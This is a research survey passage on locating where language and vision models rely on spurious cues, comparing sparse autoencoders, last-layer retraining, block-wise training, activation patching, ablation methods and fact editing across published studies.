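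Autoencoder features helped Kantamneni and colleagues discover cues. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A plain probe could have revealed the same cue, because when the researchers ran one on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. However, an autoencoder can list several possible cues separately, while the probe gives one combined score.

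### Mixed features, missing information and human judgement

The case for using features instead of layers assumes that each feature stands for one concept, but the autoencoder's sparsity term can make this false. An autoencoder with features for "pig" and "mammal" can reduce its total activation by replacing "mammal" with "mammal except pig", so that only one of the two features activates for pigs. Similarly, a gender feature might fail to activate on some gendered words because other features already cover them, and removing it would leave part of the cue in place. A feature could also combine gender with profession, and removing it would then remove useful evidence about profession.

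For the professor and nurse task, Marks and colleagues have a good answer to the second worry. After retraining, SHIFT predicted profession with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data, so it cannot have removed much that the task needed. Raters gave the 30 most influential features an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers, though, and may have found the features easier to interpret than other people would.

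Information can also remain in the reconstruction error, which SHIFT leaves in place. In Pythia-70M, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Retraining the classifier partly tests whether this information mattered. Gender still predicted every label in the biased biographies, so the classifier could have learned to use any easily read trace of it. But gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining. Some information about gender may have survived, but evidently not in a form that the classifier used instead of profession.

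In larger models, the error is a bigger problem for comparing layers. In the Gemma-2-2B autoencoders used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. A search through features could therefore miss a shortcut in a late layer because the autoencoder reproduces that layer poorly. Marks and colleagues' method also estimates the effect of each layer's error, so researchers can see when something important is missing, even if they cannot interpret it.

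Someone must also decide which features are irrelevant. In the profession task, removing the features the researchers chose gave the same accuracy (88.5%) as removing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions. But features for pronouns and female names are easy to classify. A feature for words about caring for others would be harder, because it could reflect stereotypes about women or the actual work of a nurse.

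Automatic descriptions can make these judgements worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who judged the feature by that description would have removed the best evidence for the task.

The features an autoencoder finds may also not be a representative sample of what the model computes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that the sparsity penalty favours simple cues. One feature can capture a word that often accompanies reasoning, while the reasoning itself may need many weakly active features, each of which adds to the penalty. This bias could make autoencoders good at finding shortcuts, but it could also make a model appear to depend on simple cues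 more than it does, because its sounder computation is harder to detect.

### Following a cue from layer to layer

Most autoencoders learn a separate dictionary for each layer, so a gender feature in layer 2 has no built-in link to one in layer 3. The layer 3 feature might only carry forward what the layer 2 feature detected, or it might respond to new evidence. According to earlier work that Chanin cites, even two autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features. Counting the gender features in each layer would therefore be a poor way to locate the cue.

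*SAEBench* also covers published autoencoders for layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and Karvonen and colleagues found that performance varied substantially between layers. But the removal test uses a new classifier trained at the layer being tested, so a high score at layer 12 would not show that the language model relies on gender there.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained the features at each layer to predict those at the next. In eight language models, this matched neighbouring layers more closely than comparable methods did. They did not study shortcuts, but their method could help test whether a gender feature in a later layer depends on an earlier one. If it does, removing the earlier feature should weaken the later one, whereas a later feature with its own source of evidence should remain active.

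## Retraining part of the network to see where reliance lies

BERT stopped relying on word overlap after McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to its training data, but any of its layers could have changed. Freezing most of the network makes such an experiment more informative. If training only a few layers removes the reliance, the frozen layers must already have held the information the model needed to answer correctly. The shortcut's location is harder to infer, because the retrained layers may have learned to ignore a cue that still reaches them from the frozen ones.

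### A new last layer

The simplest version retrains only the final linear layer, which turns the network's last vector into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this in four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on data that contain the cue.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
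3. Select held-out examples so that every combination of label and cue is equally common, which means the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Train a new last layer on these examples.

One test used MNLI, where the cue was a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis. The table gives the number of training pairs in each of the six groups.

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
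| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Of the hypotheses with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. On data with these proportions, a model could get every pair in the two smallest groups wrong and lose only 1.7 points of average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy,

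WGA = min_g A_g

where A_g is the accuracy on group g. The smallest group has only 613 held-out pairs, so a balanced selection contains 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs, less than 2% of the size of the training set. They trained the new layer on ten random selections and averaged the weights.

The task in their other text dataset, CivilComments, is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The cue is a mention of a group of people, such as women or Muslims, which is more common in toxic comments. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) repeated both tests in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using a version of CivilComments that merges all such mentions into one attribute. All of these results are for BERT.

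| Study | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | MNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | CivilComments (merged) | 61.0 | 78.8 |

The larger gains on CivilComments are harder to interpret. Only 11% of the training comments in the merged version are toxic, compared with half of those in a balanced selection. This difference alone would make the new layer predict "toxic" more often, even if it relied on the cue as much as before. Average accuracy on CivilComments also fell in the first study, from 92.1% to 87.2%.

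A comparison by Izmailov and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained all of BERT with equal weight on toxic and non-toxic comments, regardless of the cue, and stopped when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, about the same as with a new last layer. On MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, equal weighting raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.0%. The MNLI gains from a new last layer are therefore better evidence that the layer relied less on the cue.

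Training the whole network against the cue did not help much more than retraining only the last layer. One such method, group DRO, focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the second study, it reached 73.5% on MNLI, less than a point above last-layer retraining. The gap was larger in the first study, at 3 points (77.7% against 74.7%). Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly improves how the last layer weights the features and does little to improve the features themselves.

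### What the frozen layers supply

A new last layer could in principle learn the task by itself, as an overly flexible probe can. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues trained one on a BERT that had never been trained on MNLI. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 73.8% when BERT had first been trained on MNLI in the ordinary way. BERT must therefore have learned most of the useful features from the biased data. The same training also made negation easier to decode, raising worst-group accuracy at detecting it from 69.9% to 83.6%, and replacing the last layer leaves that information in the network.

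A network trained on data with a shortcut does not always contain the features that a new last layer needs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label, but the digit was easier to recognise. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, a new last layer did about as well as one added to a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%.

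If retraining the last layer fails, earlier layers may still contain the information needed. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard useful attributes before the last layer. They trained a classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Even when worst-group accuracy improves, a model may still rely on shortcuts. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that models with a retrained last layer remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

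### A repair away from the source

Retraining the last layer can fix a model's errors without showing which layer introduced the shortcut. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers. The first measures the evidence for a contradiction, and the second is 1 if the hypothesis has a negation word and 0 otherwise. The layer adds the first number to twice the second and answers "contradiction" if the total is positive. An entailed pair with the word "never" might have the vector (−1, 1), which gives +1 and a wrong answer. A retrained last layer that ignores the second number gets −1 and answers correctly. The second number could have come from layer 1 or layer 11, and removing it there would have worked just as well.

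Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured this difference directly, but only in vision models. They divided each network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, and trained some blocks on clean images and others on skewed images, in which a cue usually matched the label. The cues were a small digit in the corner of the picture, the background behind a bird, and the gender of a person whose hair colour the network had to classify.

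Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two networks side by side, because each block has to adapt to its neighbours, and training the blocks separately and joining them afterwards would not work well. To train blocks 0 to 2 on clean images and the rest on skewed ones, for example, they trained one network entirely on clean images and copied its blocks 0 to 2 into the second network after every step. Only blocks 3 to 5 of the second network learned from skewed images.

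They then measured error rates on clean test images. For any set of blocks B,

encoding(B) = error(all skewed) − error(B clean, rest skewed)

forgetting(B) = error(B skewed, rest clean) − error(all clean)

Encoding is the number of errors avoided by keeping B clean. Forgetting is the number of errors that remain when everything except B is clean. Researchers usually report both as a share of the difference in errors between the fully skewed and fully clean networks.

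For DeiT-Ti, a small image transformer, the digit cue raised the error rate from 3.4% to 17.5%. Keeping only block 3 clean avoided 49% of the extra errors, and keeping only block 2 clean avoided 43%. The six single-block shares add up to 151%, so they overlap. A single skewed block caused at most 1% of the extra errors when the other five were clean. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the four architectures.

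To allow for the overlap, Tsoy and Konstantinov also started with block 0 and added one block at a time. The table shows what percentage of the extra errors each added block contributed in DeiT-Ti. Block 0 is the initial convolution, blocks 1 to 4 are equal groups of transformer layers, and block 5 is the final linear layer.

| Block | Encoding: digit | Encoding: background | Encoding: gender | Forgetting: digit | Forgetting: background | Forgetting: gender |
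|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 40.3 | 19.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 25.0 | 58.9 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 80.6 | 68.6 | 84.7 |

In the last row, training only the final layer on clean images removed 69% to 85% of the extra errors, while training only that layer on skewed images produced at most 7% of them. The final layer is thus a good place to repair these shortcuts, but training it on skewed data does little harm if the earlier blocks were trained on clean data.

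Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow blocks mostly encode the cue and deep blocks mostly forget the features needed for the task. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for what happens in block 5. Retraining that one linear layer restores most of the accuracy, so the features must largely have survived up to that point, as they did in BERT.

The location also depends on the cue. DeiT-Ti encoded the digit mainly in blocks 1 and 2 but gender mainly in block 4, and the convolutional networks tended to encode cues later than DeiT-Ti. An earlier version, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, presented at ICLR 2025, found that even similar patches could affect different layers. Patches on every image of a class affected deeper layers more than patches on only some of the class's images did.

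A clean block can even make a network worse. In VGG-11, a convolutional network, keeping only block 4 clean raised the error rate on the hair-colour task from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was poorly suited to encoding gender, so the other blocks mixed gender with the features needed for hair colour. Their measurements helped predict which blocks would benefit from a different learning rate or from freezing, but explained only 32% to 54% of the variation in success. They recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and architecture. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) similarly found that training a few neighbouring layers of an image classifier could work better than training all of them, but that the best layers depended on how the data had changed.

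### Partial retraining in language models

There seems to be no comparable block-by-block experiment on a current large language model. The closest evidence comes from Laya, the small model that often follows misplaced option names. One fine-tuned version did so on 59% of all 951 test questions. Khan and colleagues trained a second version with extra copies of some questions in which they had changed the option names, and the rate fell to 11%. Training with only the copies that put names on the wrong descriptions lowered the rate to 7%, while training with only the copies that used neutral replacements, such as letters, left it at 52%.

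Copying layers 0 to 13 from the second version into the first produced 66% of the reduction, and copying layers 14 to 27 instead produced 65%. The first result is surprising because the original model reads the names mainly in layers 14 to 19, which that transplant left unchanged. Changing earlier layers can therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut even when the layers that do most of this reading keep their original weights. In a second pair of models, the two halves produced only 21% and 45% of the reduction, so each half's contribution can vary even within one architecture.

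When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions in the retrained versions, these versions still followed misplaced names on 56% to 58% of questions. Training had apparently given the descriptions more influence without removing the names' influence.

The result of swapping layers between models can depend on the direction of the swap. Laubrock combined layers from models before and after fine-tuning and tested how well the combined models distinguished human from AI writing. In Apertus, an open model, the changes to the first eight layers were necessary for the effect of fine-tuning but not sufficient. Putting the original first eight layers under the fine-tuned upper layers undid the effect, but putting the fine-tuned first eight under the original upper layers did not produce it. The effect appeared only when the first sixteen layers came from the fine-tuned model.

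Laubrock also exchanged activations between the two versions. Fine-tuning had reduced Apertus's ability to tell the texts apart to about chance, with a sensitivity of −0.04. Inserting the original model's activations at the question positions restored sensitivity to +0.41, close to the original +0.43, while inserting them at the text positions did not help. The fine-tuned model still represented the relevant information but no longer used it properly. A new last layer can repair this kind of failure, although here the change was earlier in the network. The experiment did not involve a planted cue.

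An older approach uses a model's shallow layers to find the training examples that a shortcut can solve. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached a small classifier to layer 3 of BERT's 12 layers. When this classifier gave the right label a probability p above 0.8, they weighted the main model's loss on that example by 1 − p. They also added noise to the layer 3 vectors of the words the classifier attended to most. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 71.2%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 83.2%.

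The gain came mostly from the weighting. HANS accuracy was 68.6% with the weighting alone and 62.8% with the noise alone, which is barely above ordinary BERT. Ghaddar and colleagues also chose their settings using the test sets, which may have inflated the gains somewhat. The small classifier gave high probabilities to examples with strong word overlap or telling words such as "not", so layer 3 contains enough information to use these cues. But the weighting can change every layer of the main model, as can PragWorld's layer penalties, so the improvement does not show that the shortcut was in layer 3.

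A small change in a layer's weights can still matter, so looking for the layers that training changes most can miss important ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo 2 13B hardly changed the weights of early layers, while the changes past the midpoint grew with depth. Yet swapping either early or late layers between the original and fine-tuned models lowered performance.

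Yan and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning had brought out memorised answers. They replaced some of each layer's MLP weights with their average value and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effect peaked around layers 21 and 22 for two of the three MLP matrices, and Yan and colleagues interpret this peak as where training had changed the model most. But the test measures how much the trained model depends on those weights, and the model might have depended on them just as much before training. Restoring the original weights one layer at a time would show which changes mattered.

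## When methods name different layers

The studies so far usually differ in model, task and method, so when they point to different layers it is hard to say why. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) kept the models and the task the same and changed the method. They studied language models that solve a maths problem but fail once it contains typos or similar noise. Three reasonable methods of identifying the layers responsible for the failure each gave a different result.

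### Three maps of one failure

Labiosa and colleagues corrupted GSM8K problems in six ways: typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The first map shows where noise changes the model's vectors most. For each layer L, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all token positions, once for the clean problem and once for the noisy one, and calculated

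LRD(L) = 1 − cos(h̄_clean, h̄_noisy)

This layer-wise representation divergence is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma, divergence started large and had fallen by 21% to 60% at the last layer. In the other three models, it started small and grew with depth, except under homophones. This growth was greater in larger models. In Qwen2.5, average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times at 7 billion and 4.10 times at 14 billion.

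The second map comes from activation patching. The researchers took problems that a model solved when clean and failed when noisy, inserted the clean activations at one layer, and counted how often this restored the right answer. As a reliability check, they patched every layer at once, which ought to restore nearly all the answers. It restored 100% in Phi-3.5-mini and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but at most 67% in the other three models, below the 80% they required. Single-layer patches worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5-mini. In Llama-3-8B they worked best at layer 1 and still helped up to layer 8.

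In the two models that passed the check, layers with higher divergence tended to have lower patching recovery. The rank correlation was −0.88 in Phi-3.5-mini and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because neighbouring layers have similar values. The researchers estimate that each model provides only three to five independent observations. With three, a perfect reversal of order would occur by chance one time in six, and with five, one time in 120. The published p-values, all below 0.001, are hard to reconcile with so few independent observations.

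The method may also partly explain the sign of the correlation. A patch at an early layer gives all later layers clean input, while a patch at a late layer leaves the noisy text in the layers before it, where the model can still attend to it while writing a solution. Recovery should therefore tend to fall with depth in any model. In Llama-3-8B, where divergence rises with depth, this alone could produce a negative correlation. Phi-3.5-mini is harder to explain, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its divergence as large in the early layers, where patching also works best. The two descriptions would be consistent if divergence spiked only at the embeddings and then rose slowly.

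### Adapters that made things worse

For the third map, the researchers tried to repair the damage with LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen weights. They trained each adapter on noisy problems with clean solutions, usually in a window of five layers, and repeated the training three times. The table shows the average change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points, with layers counted from 0. The other two models are missing because the adapters had little effect on Gemma and Mistral's results depended on the learning rate.

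| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers their diagnostics flag are the most damaging places for an adapter, but the table supports a weaker claim. In Phi-3.5-mini, adapters in the two windows that cover layers 1 to 8 lowered performance by about a point each, while one in layers 10–14 lowered it by 5.3. In Llama-3-8B, layers 5–9 were the worst window in this run, but one of the new adapters the researchers trained later, in layers 10–14, lowered performance by 12.2 points. In Qwen, the worst window was layers 8–11, which a different diagnostic,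 based on weights and gradients, had picked as the best. Patching was thus a poor guide to where an adapter would help, but adapters did the most harm in the middle layers and the least in the deepest.

The proposed explanation for the harm is that patching and adapting work very differently. A patch supplies exactly the right activations for an input that the model is known to get wrong. An adapter has to learn one correction and apply it to every input, including clean ones, so every later layer receives altered vectors. Labiosa and colleagues call this cascade disruption. On clean problems, the adapted models matched the originals exactly until the adapter and diverged after it.

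The total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters, partly because they have more layers after them to disturb. Divergence cannot fully explain the harm, since the middle windows did more harm than the earliest ones. Across six windows, more disruption was correlated with lower accuracy in all four models tested (−0.43 to −0.66), but none of the correlations was significant.

The training settings may matter too. Every Mistral window lost accuracy, by up to 19.4 points, but when the researchers retrained one adapter at a fifth of the learning rate, that adapter gained 0.1 points. They report no such check for the other models. On MMLU, where the model gives only a short answer, almost all the harm disappeared. Labiosa and colleagues suggest the damage builds up over a long written solution, as a small loss of accuracy at each step would.

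An earlier version of the experiment gave much more promising results, but its test cut every answer off after 100 tokens, often before the line with the final number, and scored truncated solutions as empty. A model could therefore score higher by writing shorter solutions, without solving more problems. In that version, the researchers added a training penalty that discouraged adapters from moving the model's vectors, and an adapter in layers 15–19 of Phi-3.5-mini appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. An ordinary adapter in Qwen2.5-7B went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. TALE's gain on GSM8K-Hard might also reflect shorter answers rather than more solved problems. Labiosa and colleagues recommend comparing any such intervention with a control whose answers are equally long.

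### Typos and cues

A typo is different from a shortcut. It damages evidence that the model needs, whereas a cue such as an actor's name is perfectly legible, and the trouble is that the model relies on it. Noisy text also has an obvious counterpart to patch in, the clean text. For a cue, researchers have to construct one, such as the same review with another name. The particular layers in this study may therefore be the wrong ones for a shortcut, and so may the advice to put adapters in the deepest layers. (Retraining BERT's last layer did reduce reliance on negation words, but that experiment used balanced data and replaced a layer outright.)

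The distinction between the three measurements carries over to shortcut reliance. If researchers changed only a cue, the three maps would show which layers encode the cue, which use it, and which can be changed to remove the model's reliance on it. These need not be the same layers in a transformer, with or without typos. The warning about truncated answers also applies to any experiment that scores written reasoning.

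The study used activation patching and did not ablate any layers. Ablation adds two more sources of disagreement, because later layers can compensate for the missing component and the result can depend on what replaces it.

### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance, the layer's direct contribution to the leading answer's logit and the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

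For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 compensated by contributing more than before. They call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

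The change in the logit is the sum of the lost contribution and the later layers' response. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it made up about 70% of the loss. Suppose a layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit. Removing it changes the logit by

−2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6

Another layer might add only 1.0, but no other layer compensates when it is removed, so ablating it removes the full 1.0. The first layer then ranks highest by direct contribution, while the second ranks highest by ablation.

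Compensation by later layers could hide a shortcut in the same way. Path patching avoids this problem, and removing the compensating layer as well would expose the shortcut. Publishing direct contributions alongside ablation effects also helps, because a large gap between them suggests that later layers have adjusted.

The gap between a layer's direct contribution and its net effect probably varies in size between models. Patrawala and colleagues compared neighbouring layers during ordinary processing and found systematic corrections in Llama 3 and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of their layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. These corrections differ from a response to ablation, but they are one reason to expect that a layer's direct contribution will be a worse guide to its net effect in Llama than in Phi.

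### What replaces the missing output

Switching off a component means replacing its output with some other value, which later layers then receive. Suppose an MLP's output along one direction is always between 4.5 and 5.5, and its position in that range carries the information. Setting it to 0 removes the information but also shifts the output by about 5, to a value that later layers never received in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. A spoofed value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or produce a combination of signals that no real input would.

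Zeroing a component that has no role in a task can make it look important, because doing so can disturb a later component that does have a role, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more components to preserve accuracy if they replaced the rest with zeros than if they used averages.

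Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average. Resample ablation, which McGrath and colleagues used, replaces the output with the component's output on another input and averages the results over many such replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compared these two methods with zeroing and with its own method, which replaces the output with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. The comparison covered the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification.

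| Replacement | Effect of the optimal constant, as a share of this replacement's effect (median) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled output | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The counterfactual method replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so it changes little besides the relevant information. By the first measure, about nine-tenths of the typical effect of zeroing came from the choice of zero rather than from lost information. Zeroing also ranks the components in a noticeably different order (second column), which matters more for locating anything. Resampling can also distort the results, because an output from another sentence can carry misleading information.

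Mean ablation would be especially useful in PragWorld because it could help distinguish a layer's constant bias from effects that depend on the conversation. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. An MLP that pushes every answer towards "no" by the same amount would therefore still do so after mean ablation over PragWorld's own questions. If the gain from zeroing a harmful layer disappeared when the average replaced zero, a constant push would be the likely explanation. If the gain remained, the layer must have been doing something that depends on the conversation. Vashistha and colleagues used only zeros. Naim and colleagues removed whole layers, which also amounts to setting their output to zero, so the same test would be informative there. *How Much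 Do Circuits Tell Us?* sets a good example by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with averages.

Results from any replacement need a matched control, meaning an equally large change that should have no specific effect. In Labiosa and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, inserting random activations restored 20.5% of the failed answers. Inserting clean activations at the least effective layer restored 26.2%, which would look like a modest success without the random-activation comparison.

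### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a sound localisation may be a poor guide to where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country in which a university is located. Researchers have well-developed methods for both localising and editing facts.

The study used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. It added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To change the fact, it used ROME, which edits one matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. If an edit works best where the fact is stored, a layer with a strong tracing effect should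 also be a good layer to edit.

Edits to GPT-J were not more successful where tracing showed stronger effects. At layer 6 (of 28, counting from 1), which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for most of the variance, leaving little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. It did best when the edit had to make the model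 produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, which suggests that localisation and repair agree better when their tasks are nearly the same.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. If so, an edit to another layer can override what the storing layers contribute. The researchers found this surprising because layers normally depend on the right input from earlier layers. Their suggestion is more plausible given evidence that the middle layers of Llama 2 share a format and can partly work when run in a different order.

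The experiments cover short factual prompts and two older models, so they don't show that localisation is useless for removing a shortcut. Erasing a fact is the closest case to removing a shortcut, and there too the best layer to edit was largely independent of where tracing found the fact. Even if suppressing PragWorld's harmful layers had made a model more robust, that would have been weak evidence that those layers carried a shortcut.

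### Three models, many lists

Several of the studies include Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each, or Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. The table lists the layers that each study singles out in these models, numbered from 0 where the published numbering is clear. It leaves out Labiosa and colleagues' Llama results because they used the older Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Study | Task | Method | Layers, counted from 0 | Published numbering |
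|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Vashistha and colleagues | Questions about dialogues | Zero one MLP | Useful: 2, 9, 16. Harmful: 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17, 31 | From 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Labiosa and colleagues | Noisy maths problems | Patch in clean activations | Most effective: 1–8 | From 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Labiosa and colleagues | Noisy maths problems | Train an adapter | Most harm: 10–14. Least: 27–31 | From 0 |
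| Qwen2.5-7B | Vashistha and colleagues | Questions about dialogues | Zero one MLP | Useful: 0, 3, 13. Harmful: 5, 15, 19, 20 | From 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nepal and colleagues | Maths problems | Zero one layer | Most needed after the first few: 23 | From 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mishra and colleagues | Physics with an irrelevant detail | Switch off attention heads | 16, as published | Embeddings are 0 in the probe results |
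| Qwen2.5-7B | Labiosa and colleagues | Noisy maths problems | Train an adapter | Most harm: 8–11. Least: 24–27 | From 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vashistha and colleagues | One question about a dialogue | Patch in an altered conversation | Confidence rises at 5 and falls between 15 and 16 | From 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Naim and colleagues | Long arithmetic problems | Remove whole layers | Harmful: 2 | From 1 |
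| Llama-3.1-8B | Naim and colleagues | Easy school science | Remove whole layers | Harmful as a set: 18, 19, 20, 28, 31 | From 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nepal and colleagues | Maths problems | Zero one layer | Most needed after the first few: 15, 18 | From 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues | Science questions with a user's wrong opinion | Patch the last position | Opinion arrives from about 12, answer chosen from 17 | From 0 |

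Some rows list overlapping layers. Three of the seven layers that PragWorld labels harmful in Phi-3.5-mini (5, 6 and 7) fall within the range where patching rescued noisy maths problems. This is no evidence of a common cause, because seven layers drawn at random would overlap with that range at least as much about 22% of the time. The two results also differ in meaning, since zeroing the MLPs in layers 5 to 7 helped the model answer questions about dialogues, while patching showed that the model solves maths problems better when the vectors at those layers are free of noise.

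In the two patching results for Llama-3.1-8B, an altered conversation and a user's opinion both have their main effect somewhere between layers 12 and 17. The model may turn information from the prompt into an answer at roughly this depth, whatever the task. If so, a change there would be a normal part of answering and weak evidence about shortcuts. The result for the altered conversation also comes from a single example.

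Most of the differences have ordinary explanations. A layer's MLP can help while its attention heads do harm, so zeroing MLPs and switching off heads may give different results for the same layer. That could be why Vashistha and colleagues list no MLP to match Mishra and colleagues' heads in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B. Tasks also require different information, which is presumably why layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B can be vital for maths but dispensable for school science. Counting correct answers can also miss a change in confidence that a patching experiment would detect.

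Disagreement could remain even with one model, one task and one set of questions. Imagine a four-layer model in which layer 1 detects a cue and records it in a direction that does not affect the output. Layer 2 adds 0.5 for the right answer, based on sound evidence. Layer 3 reads the record of the cue and adds 2.0 for the wrong answer, and layer 4 reverses half of whatever layer 3 has added. The logit difference is

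0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −0.5

and the model answers wrongly. A probe can detect the cue from layer 1 onwards. Direct contributions single out layer 3. Zeroing layer 1 or layer 3 raises the total to +0.5, so ablation labels both of them harmful, although layer 1 only detects the cue. Training layer 4 alone to reverse all of layer 3's contribution also gives +0.5, and it leaves the layers that detect and use the cue exactly as they were.
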